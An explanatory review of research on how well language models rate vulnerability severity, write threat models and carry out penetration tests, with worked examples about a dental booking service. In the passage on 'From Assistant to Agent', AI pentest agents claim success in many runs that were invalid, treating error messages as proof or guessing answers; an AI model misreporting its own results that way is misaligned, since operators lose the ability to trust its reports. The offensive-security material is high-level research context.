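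Anthropic's ledger rates flaws only as low, medium, high or critical. Garrity complains in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger doesn't give the reasoning behind its ratings, so outsiders can't tell why Claude rates flaws too highly. In September he compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers therefore gave a high or critical rating to at most 56% of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical.

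Some of this gap comes from how Anthropic chose the findings. It gives priority to those that Claude rates high or critical, a group that included only 27% of all candidates in May. Selecting the highest ratings from any imperfect judge brings in many that are too high and leaves out those that are too low. This selection also affects the share that outside reviewers confirmed as serious, which was 62.4%.

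The curl reports don't have that problem, because Claude had rated nearly all of them low. If its errors went equally in both directions, the maintainers should have raised some of those ratings, but they raised none. They lowered the one medium rating to low and decided that 40 of the 44 low-rated reports were not vulnerabilities. Curl's stricter standard contributed to this, but the result still suggests that Claude tends to overrate flaws.

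Models may do better when they judge known flaws using more information. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *AEAS*, built a system in which a language model reads the attack code and documentation that people have published about a flaw. It runs nothing. The system then calculates a severity score from the model's answers. Six security professionals compared its scores with CVSS and EPSS for 150 flaws, and marked each score as too high, too low or about right:

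| Score | About right | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEAS | 91.3% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| CVSS | 53.3% | 46.0% | 0.7% |
| EPSS | 45.3% | 53.3% | 1.3% |

The researchers hid which system had produced each score, and none of the six experts who judged the scores had worked on AEAS. But the experts came from an institution that collaborated on the project, and only one of them judged each flaw, so we can't tell from the study how often two experts would have agreed. They also judged the scores from experience, not against what attackers later did. The comparison puts EPSS at a particular disadvantage because EPSS estimates the chance of an attack, not the severity of the flaw.

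The 91.3% figure may also overstate how well AEAS assesses these flaws. In a smaller test, GPT-4o-mini, the model behind the scores, correctly answered only 64% of detailed questions, such as whether an attacker would need special access. Either the errors cancel out when the system combines the answers, as Shen and colleagues suggest, or "about right" was an easy standard to meet. AEAS also gives flaws with no published attack code a low score by default. That may be reasonable for ranking known flaws, but it would be a bad way to judge a new one, because nobody has had time to publish attack code for it.

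In *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, a February 2026 workshop paper, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues tested three models without such a scoring formula. They asked the models about 384 known flaws, using 12 styles of prompt. The questions came from a framework CISA uses to prioritise flaws, and covered whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control the attacker would gain, and how much harm the attack would do to the organisation and to people.

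The best result was an F1 score of 0.82, for Gemini Flash 1.5 on the question of whether anyone was exploiting the flaw. Across all the models, prompts and questions, the average F1 score was 0.39 for flaws published before the models' training ended and 0.44 for later ones. The researchers had expected higher scores on the earlier flaws. They suggest that outdated reports in the training data may have caused errors, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

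Even the 0.82 is not evidence that a model can predict attacks. The prompts included whatever several public databases held about each flaw. For 20 flaws, that included an entry in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, so the model only had to read the answer. The answer key also had errors. For one flaw, CISA's data listed no exploitation or proof of concept, although another database had published a demonstration. All three models are very old, so the low averages are weak evidence about current ones.

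### Few flaws attract attackers

In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with the help of AI. That is 1.3%, roughly the rate for vulnerabilities overall (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By November, attackers had used two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic's programme, or 0.5%. At the general rate, attackers would have used about six, so the difference could be chance.

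VulnCheck presents the two cases as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. They are fair evidence that there has been no wave of attacks using these particular flaws so far, but they reveal little about whether the flaws are exploitable. If every flaw that attackers haven't used counted as a mistaken prediction, AI tools would have a precision of about 1%, and human researchers would do no better.

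Attackers concentrate on certain kinds of software. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for 163 of the nearly 500 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in that half-year. A flaw in a less common program may be just as easy to exploit but offer fewer victims. Attackers also need time. The median delay between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list was 80 days, and many of Anthropic's findings were newer than that. When maintainers release a fix before the details become public, attackers have fewer targets as users update. VulnCheck's count also excludes attacks that nobody has noticed.

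The report to the maintainers about the serious curl flaw from September included a complete demonstration that an attacker could run code on a victim's computer. But Stenberg thought a real attack would be extremely difficult, because it depended on the victim's exact software and on the victim uploading data to a hostile server. An attempt would most likely cause a crash. The maintainers therefore rated the flaw high instead of critical, but still released the fix two weeks early.

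## Do threat models written by language models name the flaws that are really there?

The predictions described so far concerned existing software, but threat modelling often starts when a team has only a design and wants to know how someone could attack the finished system. A threat model is a structured list of those possible attacks, and a language model can write one from a diagram and a few documents. Researchers checked one such tool against two applications with 70 known flaws, and its threats covered up to 65 of them. But other researchers found that similar tools did poorly when they compared the tools' output with the work of human experts.

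### From a diagram to a list of threats

Suppose a dental practice wants a small web service for appointments. Patients book on a website, which stores the bookings in a database. A second program reads the database every night and sends reminders through a company that delivers text messages.

The team first draws a data flow diagram, which shows where data enters the system, where it goes and where it is stored. A basic diagram has four types of element: external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes (running programs), data stores and the data flows that connect them. The booking service has two external entities (the patients and the message company), two processes (the website and the reminder program), one data store and six data flows.

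Next, the team asks what could go wrong with each element. The best-known method for this is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of six types of threat:

| Category | Meaning | Example for the booking service |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | Someone logs in as a patient |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An outsider alters bookings in the database |
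| Repudiation | Denying an action | A patient denies cancelling, and the service kept no record |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Patients can open each other's appointments |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | Fake bookings fill the calendar |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one shouldn't have | A patient gets the receptionist's powers |

The STRIDE categories that apply to an element depend on its type. The usual table, reproduced in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues), gives two categories for an external entity, six for a process, and three each for a data flow and a data store. The booking service therefore has 2 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 6 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 37 combinations of element and category to consider. The number grows quickly with the size of the system. In *Emerging Challenges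 in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) analysed a small company's system for writing market reports, with 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities, which would make 166 combinations.

The team then lists the threats that seem plausible, ranks them by likelihood and harm, and decides what to do about the worst ones. Working through every combination can take time away from the serious threats. Tuma, in *Finding security threats that matter*, compared ordinary STRIDE with a version that focuses on the critical parts of a system. In two industrial case studies, people found threats at the same rate with either method, but found twice as many high-priority ones with the focused version.

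A language model can help with any of these steps, but most of the research concerns the list of threats. Older tools fill in the table mechanically and produce lines such as "User can be spoofed". A language model can be more specific. For a system that unlocks with face recognition, one described an attacker holding up a good photograph of the owner. Models also make mistakes that a fixed table wouldn't. Verreydt and colleagues show a list from STRIDE-GPT, a language-model tool, in which one "threat" was advice to log every login attempt.

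A sensible threat may not correspond to a flaw. "Patients can open each other's appointments" is a reasonable warning for any booking service, but it describes an exploitable flaw only if the developers leave out the check that prevents it. The diagram usually doesn't show whether that check exists. Van den Berghe, Joosen and their colleagues argue that data flow diagrams are poor at representing security concepts and deployment information. A network rule like the ones in AWS's test might not appear in the diagram.

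### Scoring the list against known flaws

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used two applications deliberately built with flaws for security training. AzureGoat, a web application on Microsoft's cloud, had 7 known flaws, and VulnBank, a mock bank with AI customer support, had 63.

The researchers, from the Blekinge Institute of Technology and the telecoms company Ericsson, compared two tools. ThreMoLIA, which members of the team developed, gives GPT-5 a description of the system and material from threat catalogues, some of them specific to AI. The Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool applies fixed rules to a diagram. Neither tool received the list of known flaws. An expert then marked a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that would let someone exploit it.

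| Application | Tool and material | Known flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, data flow diagram only | 46 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with some project documents | 54 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, with more documents | 52 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, previous two results merged | 58 of 63 |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |

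The merged result is the best, but it isn't fair to compare it with a single run of Microsoft's tool. ThreMoLIA's 46 with only the diagram is a fairer comparison, though repetition may have raised that figure too. The researchers ran each ThreMoLIA configuration three times and used "aggregated results", without explaining how they combined them. If they counted every flaw that appeared in any of the three runs, a single run would do worse.

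Some of the difference also comes from the type of flaw. Ten of VulnBank's flaws were in its AI customer support, and Microsoft's tool missed all of them. Without those ten, it covered 35 of 53 flaws (66%), while ThreMoLIA's merged result covered 48 of 53 (91%). Microsoft's tool found every browser-side flaw and every flaw in session management (how a website keeps track of who has logged in). A team whose application has no AI features would probably gain less from switching to ThreMoLIA than the overall figures suggest, though it might still gain quite a lot.

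It is harder to rule out that GPT-5 was already familiar with the applications. Both are public, so it may have seen them and their flaws during training. Adamov and colleagues renamed the applications before giving the model their descriptions, but it might still recognise them from their structure. Even without recognising them, a model could name many of their flaws by listing the textbook flaws of banking applications, because these applications were built to teach such flaws. That list would be less useful for a real bank whose developers had fixed the textbook flaws and made some unusual mistakes.

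These results cover two applications and come from a team testing its own tool. They are still better evidence than a demonstration in which nobody checks the model's list of flaws.

### A longer list can't lose points

Adding a threat to a list can't lower its coverage, so a list of every conceivable threat would score 100%.

Suppose a tool wrote ten threats for each of the booking service's 37 combinations, and the list included all three of the service's real flaws. Coverage would be 100%, but precision would be 3 of 370, or less than 1%, if only those three threats counted as correct. Reading the list at five minutes per threat would take about 31 hours.

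A vague threat can also match more flaws. "An attacker could access patient data" arguably describes a missing permission check, a database injection flaw and a stolen backup, but a developer reading it wouldn't know where to look for any of them. The expert in the study must have required a closer match at least some of the time, because Microsoft's tool produces fairly generic threats and still missed 44% of VulnBank's flaws. But the researchers acknowledge that deciding how close a match has to be takes judgement.

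Adamov and colleagues did not penalise extra threats because, they argue, a threat can be valid even if the application has no corresponding flaw, and the number of valid threats has no theoretical limit. ThreMoLIA also uses a language model to check its own output and remove invented threats. The researchers plan to report precision in a later paper.

This argument makes sense for a team that hasn't started programming. A warning about missing permission checks is useful if it leads the developers to include them, and it would be odd to call the warning wrong because they did. The argument works less well for a team deciding what to repair in a finished system, which needs to know which threats are flaws now. The team can't tell from 92% coverage whether it would have to read 70 threats or 700 to find those flaws.

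### Scoring the list against people

Most researchers have judged these threat models by comparing them with people's work. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) collected 56 threat models that six tools had generated for two applications with biometric login, such as face recognition. They compared these with four sets of threats representing the work of novices and experts, and matched the threats using a program that measures how similar sentences are in meaning.

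The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on the threats that experts had identified. The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability, so some of the poor performance may come from how the tools used their models.

The automatic matching makes the comparison easy to repeat, but it can miss a match when two sentences describe the same threat in different words, and it can produce a false match when they use nearly the same words about different parts of the system. The human lists are also incomplete. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that analysts using STRIDE tend to overlook threats. If a model's output includes a real threat that all the human analysts missed, this kind of scoring doesn't count it as correct.

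In a narrower test in 2025, researchers at Carleton University gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories each threat belonged to. The correct answers came from published classifications. The best accuracy was 72%. One common error was missing a threat's secondary effects, such as stolen information making another attack possible.

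The follow-up, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), tested whether extra training on telecoms or security texts would help, using eight small open models and again six threats. The specialised models didn't consistently beat the general ones they were built from. In the 26 configurations where the model always gave its most likely answer, the highest F1 score after a reduction for unusable answers was 69%, achieved by Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model.

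A simple baseline makes these scores look worse. Six threats and six categories make 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the answer key has 14 yeses. A program that said yes to everything would get all 14 right and make 22 false positives, for an F1 score of 56%:

F1 = 2 × 14 ÷ (2 × 14 + 22) = 0.56

Only three of the 26 configurations beat that. Unlike coverage, F1 penalises false positives, but the penalty here was so small that ticking every box was a good strategy.

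The Carleton studies are weak evidence about whether models can find flaws, because the researchers supplied the threats and the models only had to classify them. A model could misclassify a threat and still describe it well enough for a developer to fix the problem. Six threats are also very few, and the models in both studies are far behind the best available now. The studies do suggest that teams shouldn't rely on a small model, even one with specialist training, to classify threats.

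### How one list can pass and fail

The answer key alone can turn a good score into a bad one. In this invented example, a model and an expert have each listed threats to the booking service, and a later investigation has found two real flaws:

| Threat | On the model's list | On the expert's list | Real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients can open each other's appointments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The login page allows unlimited password guesses | Yes | No | Yes |
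| Outsiders can alter the database | Yes | No | No |
| Fake bookings can fill the calendar | No | Yes | No |
| Reminders reveal the treatment to anyone who sees the phone | No | Yes | No |
| A break-in at the message company exposes phone numbers | No | Yes | No |

The model's coverage is 100% when scored against the real flaws, but 25% when scored against the expert's list, because it named only one of the expert's four threats. Researchers who count correctly could therefore report either that the model found everything or that it missed most of what an expert would notice.

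The expert's list covered only half of the real flaws, but that doesn't make it worse. Two of the other threats on it depend on how patients use their phones and on how well another company protects its data. Both could harm patients, but neither would appear in a list of flaws in the booking software. Comparing a threat model with known flaws is therefore a good way to test whether it finds mistakes in the software, but it works poorly for risks that come from outside.

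A third type of answer key is a checklist. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat modelling methods designed for AI systems to the market-report system and compared the results with OWASP's list of ten major risks for applications that use language models. One of the ten didn't apply, and the methods identified three, four and four of the other nine, respectively. None identified supply-chain vulnerabilities, such as a compromised model from an outside supplier, or excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more freedom to act than is safe.

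People did this analysis, using a tool for one of the methods, so the results don't measure what a language model would have found. They do show a problem with using human threat models as the standard. If the output of these three methods had been the answer key, a model that warned about excessive agency would have received no credit for it. The checklist is also a weak standard, because it counts a category as covered after a single threat, however many real flaws of that type the system has.

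The ThreMoLIA study and the benchmark by Mollaeefar and colleagues therefore contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. They also used different tools and applications, and an expert did the matching in one while a program did it in the other. It isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from the answer key. Scoring the same threat models against both kinds of answer key would show this.

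### Can people pick out the false threats?

If a model lists too many threats, a person could discard the false ones. How well this works depends on whether people can tell real threats from false ones using the material they have.

Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, designed an experiment to test whether these tools help people tell realistic threats from bogus ones, and published the plan before collecting the main data. Participants read about two ordinary tasks, updating code on GitHub and starting a program on Kubernetes, and judged five realistic and five bogus threats for each. In one bogus threat, an outsider without an account added code to a project. The researchers ruled this out because GitHub has settings that block such changes. Participants had either a language model to ask for advice, a data flow diagram, both, or neither.

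The researchers wrote the threats themselves, so the experiment tests whether a model's advice helps people judge threats. It doesn't directly test how well people judge threats that a model wrote, which could be harder if the model's false threats are more fluent or less obviously wrong.

Before the main experiment, Mbaka and Tuma ran a pilot with 41 master's students, about ten in each group. The last column of this table is calculated from the published averages:

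| Help available | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 70% |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 63% |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 | 52% |

Students with only the language model accepted, on average, two more real threats than students with no help, but also 1.6 more bogus ones. The advice seems to have made them more willing to accept threats without making them much better at telling real ones from bogus ones. Students with both kinds of help accepted nearly as many bogus threats as real ones, so their precision was close to the 50% they would have got by guessing.

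All the students who could consult the model took its first answer. Most of them were new to security or had only attended some lectures on it. The model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. With so few people in each group, some of the differences may be due to chance. The pilot is a reason to worry about inexperienced reviewers who trust a model too readily, but it can't show how a security professional with a current model would do.

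The students' opinions would have been a poor guide to whether the advice helped. Of the 21 students with access to the model, 14 agreed that it had been useful for the Kubernetes threats and 10 agreed that it had been useful for the GitHub threats.

*Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Mbaka, 2025), a set of slides from a July 2025 workshop, outlines the final results. Having extra material was no better than having none, having both the diagram and the model was no better than having one, and the two were equally useful. The slides don't report the scores, the number of participants, or whether the professionals that the plan called for took part. Without those details, it's hard to tell whether the extra material made no difference or the experiment was too small to detect one.

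The finding about diagrams has more support. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, had 98 students in two countries sort real threats from fabricated ones. When the students had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, adding a data flow diagram had no significant effect on how well they did. They still rated the data flow diagrams as more useful when they had both.

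## How do paper exercises compare with hands-on penetration tests?

A threat model lists what could go wrong. A company that wants to know more can have its staff talk through an attack, or have someone attempt one. Researchers who compared desk analysis with live testing on the same software found mostly different flaws with each method. Language models often failed to complete a live test even when researchers had told them which flaw to exploit.

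### Talking through an attack and attempting one

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an attack talk through an invented one together, without touching the systems. A facilitator describes the situation, asks what each person would do and adds new developments. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its flaws.

Suppose the dental practice with the online booking service holds a tabletop exercise about stolen patient records. The developer says he would take the website offline, and the receptionist asks who would then tell the patients due the next morning. The manager had assumed the messaging company would, but it gets its list of patients from the website. A penetration tester would have no reason to discover this problem, because it is in the practice's plan and not in the software.

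The exercise also relies on what the participants believe. If the developer says that nobody outside the practice can reach the database, the group works from that assumption, even if someone changed a setting last year and exposed it to the internet. A penetration tester would try to connect. But testers have limited time and permission, so they may miss things too.

Counting software flaws would undervalue a tabletop exercise, because much of what the exercise reveals is about people. The studies that compare methods on the same software used a different kind of desk analysis, in which a person reviews a static analysis scanner's alarms.

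### Different flaws, or just more of them?

In *Static analysis versus penetration testing* (2013), Scandariato, Walden and Joosen had nine participants analyse two open-source blogging applications. Static analysis found more flaws than penetration testing, and in less time. It could be the better method, but only if it also finds the flaws a penetration test would.

Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013) studied this overlap in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*. They examined three health record systems, OpenEMR, Tolven and PatientOS, using four methods. The two automated methods were a static analysis scanner and a tool that attacks the running software with inputs it generates. The two manual methods were systematic and exploratory penetration testing. In systematic testing, the tester writes a list of checks and works through it,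 while in exploratory testing, the tester decides what to try along the way.

The scanner produced the most results. Figures in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) imply that it raised 1,321 correct alarms for OpenEMR, 50 for Tolven and 145 for PatientOS. The automated testing tool found 710 flaws in OpenEMR and 22 in Tolven, and didn't work on PatientOS. Exploratory testing found eight flaws in OpenEMR, none in Tolven and one in PatientOS.

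However, Austin and colleagues found little overlap among the flaws that several methods detected. The scanner was best at finding coding errors, and systematic testing was best at finding design flaws, such as a missing login check. They recommend using at least those two methods. The scanner also raised many false alarms, with a precision of 26% on OpenEMR, 8% on PatientOS and 2% on Tolven.

Elder and colleagues repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost 4 million lines of code. Five researchers and 63 students from a security course contributed to the results:

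| Method | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws no other method found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis (two scanners) | 823 | 142 | 822 |
| Exploratory testing by hand | 185 | 165 | 157 |
| Systematic testing by hand | 37 | 32 | 11 |
| Automated testing (two tools) | 23 | 17 | 13 |

The four methods found 1,033 different flaws, of which only 30 were found by more than one method. Static analysis and live testing both found only one flaw, a setting that let error messages reveal system details. A team that used only the scanners would have missed 187 of the 329 more severe flaws, or 57%, and a team that used only live testing would have missed about 43% of them.

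The methods also found different types of flaws. Exploratory testers found 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws, while the scanners found 24. The scanners found 14 of the 19 more severe configuration mistakes. One scanner also reported 56 places where the program might fail to close a database connection or release another resource. Such a mistake is visible in the code, but a tester who uses the software for a few hours may never notice it.

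### How the counting affects the result

The scanners' total of 823 includes a separate flaw for each of 233 functions that put too few restrictions on the requests they accept. One of the automated testing tools reported a similar problem as a single flaw. If the 233 functions were counted that way, the scanners' total would fall to 591.

Differences in reporting may also hide some overlap. A scanner usually reports the line of code where the harm could occur, while a penetration tester reports the page or form that lets an attacker in. Elder and colleagues had rules for merging duplicates, but it can be hard to recognise that two such reports describe the same flaw.

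The severity ratings aren't fully comparable either. For the scanners' findings, Elder and colleagues mostly kept the scanners' own ratings, although they lowered the rating of all 233 request flaws. They also mention a warning from earlier research by Austin's team that flaws found by static analysis may be less exploitable than the others. The 142 more severe flaws may therefore include some that an attacker couldn't use.

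Sixty-two students each spent three hours on exploratory testing, 186 hours in total, and submitted 484 reports. After the researchers removed duplicates and mistakes, 185 flaws remained, about one per hour of testing. In the earlier study, six people spent a combined 30 hours on OpenEMR and found eight flaws.

The studies differ on which method finds flaws fastest. Austin and colleagues found the most flaws per hour with automated testing. In the OpenMRS study, student teams averaged 2.2 flaws an hour with exploratory testing, 1.2 with static analysis and 0.6 with automated testing. That study's researchers, who had more experience, found an estimated 18 to 32 an hour with static analysis.

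Ranking the methods by how many flaws they find is therefore risky. The evidence that they find different flaws is stronger, because a few missed duplicates could hardly explain an overlap of only one flaw. But Williams worked on both studies that measured overlap, and the four systems in those studies all keep medical records, so results from other teams and other kinds of software would be useful.

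### From naming weaknesses to finishing a test

Neither these three studies nor two recent studies of language models in penetration testing included a tabletop exercise, so they can't show whether one led by a model would predict the results of a live test on the same system. The closest is *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores a model's decisions on paper separately from the attacks it carries out.

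Yang and colleagues built 12 vulnerable web systems and used ordinary tools to collect the information visible from outside each one. Three experts then tested every system independently, and a panel of five checked their answers. The researchers scored nine models on five stages of a penetration test. At each stage they gave the model the experts' answer from the previous stage, so that a mistake in one stage didn't lower its score in the next.

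| Stage | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| List the weaknesses the system may have | 0.29 | 0.41 (Claude 3.7) |
| Keep only those that apply to this system | 0.55 | 0.78 (Claude 3.7) |
| Decide which to try next | 0.25 | 0.34 (Qwen-Max) |
| Write an attack that works | 0.26 | 0.44 (Qwen-Max) |
| Correct an attack that fails to run | 0.62 | 0.81 (GPT-OSS-120b) |

The first three stages are desk analysis, and the last two involve running something. The scores measure different things, so 0.55 in one row isn't necessarily better than 0.29 in another. For the first two stages, the score is the number of weaknesses on both the model's list and the experts' list, divided by the number on at least one list. If the experts list ten weaknesses and the model lists twelve, with six in common, there are 16 different weaknesses and the score is 6 ÷ 16, or about 0.38.

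On average, the models' lists covered 45% of the weaknesses the experts identified, with a precision of 39%. For weaknesses without a CVE number, coverage was only 17%. These weaknesses tend to be described in blog posts and forums, where they are harder to find and recognise. In the second stage, about half of the errors involved version numbers. Models often misinterpreted a range of affected versions written in mathematical symbols but interpreted the same range correctly when it was written in words.

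The third score combines how well the model's whole ranking matches the experts' with how well its top choices match theirs. Ranking the weaknesses by CVSS severity alone would have scored 0.245, almost the same as the average model. The models tended to judge each weakness separately and overlook that one might be exploitable only after another had been exploited.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o work through all the stages by itself, three times on each system. They then repeated the test with the experts' answers in place of some of its own. The counts here are calculated from the published percentages:

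| Expert answers given to GPT-4o | Successful runs, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 (31%) |
| The list of weaknesses | 18 (50%) |
| The list, reduced to those that apply | 19 (53%) |
| The reduced list and the priorities | 24 (67%) |

GPT-4o succeeded in 13 more runs when it was given correct answers to all three desk stages, so poor desk analysis seems to account for about half of its 25 original failures. It failed in the other 12 runs even with the right weaknesses in the right order. Each setting had only 36 runs, so small differences, such as the one between 18 and 19, could easily be chance.

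A more complete list of weaknesses didn't always lead to a more successful penetration test. For one system, GPT-4o listed every weakness the experts had identified, but at most two of its three live runs succeeded. For another, it listed only 11% of the weaknesses the experts had identified, yet all three runs succeeded. A test can succeed despite an incomplete list because it needs only one route that works. In the second case, the server also disclosed information during the test that pointed to a serious weakness nobody could have found from the information available at the start. Participants in a paper exercise would have received that information only if the facilitator already knew about it.

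Existing penetration testing systems running GPT-4o did no better on their own. PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of runs when people carried out its suggestions and in 31% when a program did. Two fully autonomous systems, VulnBot and PentestAgent, succeeded in 6% and 3%, respectively.

All nine models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old and have been surpassed by models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5. The field has advanced enough that OpenAI's security model produced 948 working exploits for Linux. The 31% is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but the same method of replacing one stage at a time could show where they still fail.

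### Failing with the right flaw in hand

In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined why such systems fail. They set up 20 targets, each with a publicly known flaw, and told the systems which flaw to use and what evidence to obtain. This removes much of the desk analysis, so the study doesn't test whether the systems can find flaws.

The researchers tested PentestGPT and two autonomous systems, EnIGMA and PentestAgent (a different program from the PentestAgent in Yang and colleagues' study). Each ran with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, three times per target, for 360 runs in total. The systems reported success in 132 runs, but the researchers accepted only 69 of these after reading the full record of every run.

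Nearly half of the reported successes were therefore invalid, close to the 44% that Gezgin and colleagues found for proofs of concept. Some systems treated an error message as proof that the attack had worked. Others guessed the answer or obtained it in a way unrelated to the flaw.

The best combination, PentestAgent with GPT-5.1, succeeded in 32% of runs and succeeded at least once in three attempts on half of the targets. With GPT-4.1, PentestAgent succeeded in 10% of runs. Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1 also raised PentestGPT's success rate from 7% to 25%, but EnIGMA's stayed at about 20%.

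Few of the 291 failures happened at the very beginning or end of a test. In 39%, the main problem was identifying the part of the target that the flaw affected, and in 35% it was triggering the flaw. Only 6% failed mainly at finding the target and 4% at checking the result. Yu and colleagues also recorded the causes of each failure. Most runs had more than one, so the shares add up to well over 100%:

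| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Could not turn knowledge of the flaw into a working procedure | 80.8% |
| Repeated something that had already failed in the same run | 66.7% |
| Relied on tools or files that were not available | 56.4% |
| Drifted into work unrelated to the flaw | 56.0% |
| Used the wrong standard for success | 49.8% |
| Connected the flaw to the wrong part of the target | 42.6% |
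| Used a suitable tool incorrectly | 39.9% |
| Repeated a mistake from an earlier run | 35.7% |
| Made partial progress but did not obtain the required evidence | 7.9% |

Some of these errors could also occur in a paper exercise. In one run, EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 was given a flaw in the monitoring program Zabbix, mistook it for a flaw in phpMyAdmin, and searched for the wrong software. Repeating a mistake from an earlier run is less surprising, since the researchers ran each attempt independently. The labels also involve some judgement. Two researchers assigned them separately, agreed on 85% of the individual decisions, and settled the rest with a third researcher.

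Among PentestGPT's failed runs, the share with a wrong standard for success fell from 32% to 7% with the newer model, GPT-5.1. But the share in which the system couldn't turn its knowledge into a working procedure stayed at 62%.

Every target in the study was exploitable, but 81% of the runs produced no valid success. A company that took one failed run as evidence that a flaw was harmless would often dismiss an exploitable one. The study included no repaired targets, so it can't be used to estimate how often a live test would raise a false alarm by reporting an invalid success on a repaired system.

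## When does desk analysis mislead a safety decision?

Suppose the dental practice's booking service is ready and a language model has reviewed its code. The practice can release the service, delay it, fix what the model flagged or pay for more tests. The right choice depends on how likely an exploitable flaw is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### What a mistake costs

A false alarm takes up developers' time and may cause a delay, while the harm from a missed flaw depends on what attackers do with it. Suppose the model reports that patients can open each other's appointments, and that adding the missing check would cost €500. If the flaw is real and left unfixed, the practice's expected loss is €25,000, allowing for the chance that nobody exploits it.

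Write *p* for the probability that the report is right, *K* for the cost of the repair and *L* for the expected loss from a real flaw. Repairing costs *K* whether or not the flaw is real, and doing nothing costs *pL* on average. The repair is therefore worthwhile when

*p* > *K* ÷ *L*

Here the threshold is 500 ÷ 25,000, or 2%, so a report from a reviewer with only 8% precision would justify the repair. If the repair meant rebuilding the service for €15,000, the threshold would be 60%, and the practice should look for better evidence first. More testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. When a repair takes an hour and a test takes a day, it usually makes sense to repair the code without testing whether the flaw is exploitable.

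OpenAI's rules for its own research set a very low threshold for stopping work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false. This will stop some harmless work, but the company can restart a halted job, whereas it may be unable to undo the harm from a real incident.

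### The risk left after a clean report

If the model reports nothing, the practice needs to know how likely it is that a passed item is flawed. With the same symbols as before (*b* for the base rate, *m* for the false negative rate and *f* for the false positive rate), the model wrongly passes *bmN* of *N* items and rightly passes (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)*N*. The remaining risk is the wrongly passed items divided by all passed items:

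remaining risk = *bm* ÷ [*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

If half of the items are flawed, this simplifies to *m* ÷ (*m* + 1 − *f*). The error rates AWS measured for Claude Opus 5 with the direct prompt give 0.052 ÷ (0.052 + 0.585), or about 8%. The rates for GPT-5.4 with the proof prompt give 0.336 ÷ (0.336 + 0.899), or about 27%.

| Model and prompt | Samples passed as safe | Passed samples that are flawed |
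|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 10% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct | 32% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4, proof | 62% | 27% |

The proof prompt made GPT-5.4's reports of flaws much more reliable but its "safe" verdicts much less reliable. The same happened with all twelve models in the AWS test. A model that needs more evidence before it reports a flaw will pass more safe code, but also more code with real flaws. "Safe" verdicts are more reliable with the direct prompt but rare, since GPT-5.4 passed only a tenth of the samples with it.

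If a model barely met AWS's minimum standard, with both error rates at 10%, the remaining risk on a set like this would be 10%. Flaws are rarer in ordinary code. If one item in a hundred is flawed, the remaining risk per item falls to about 0.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.4 with the proof prompt.

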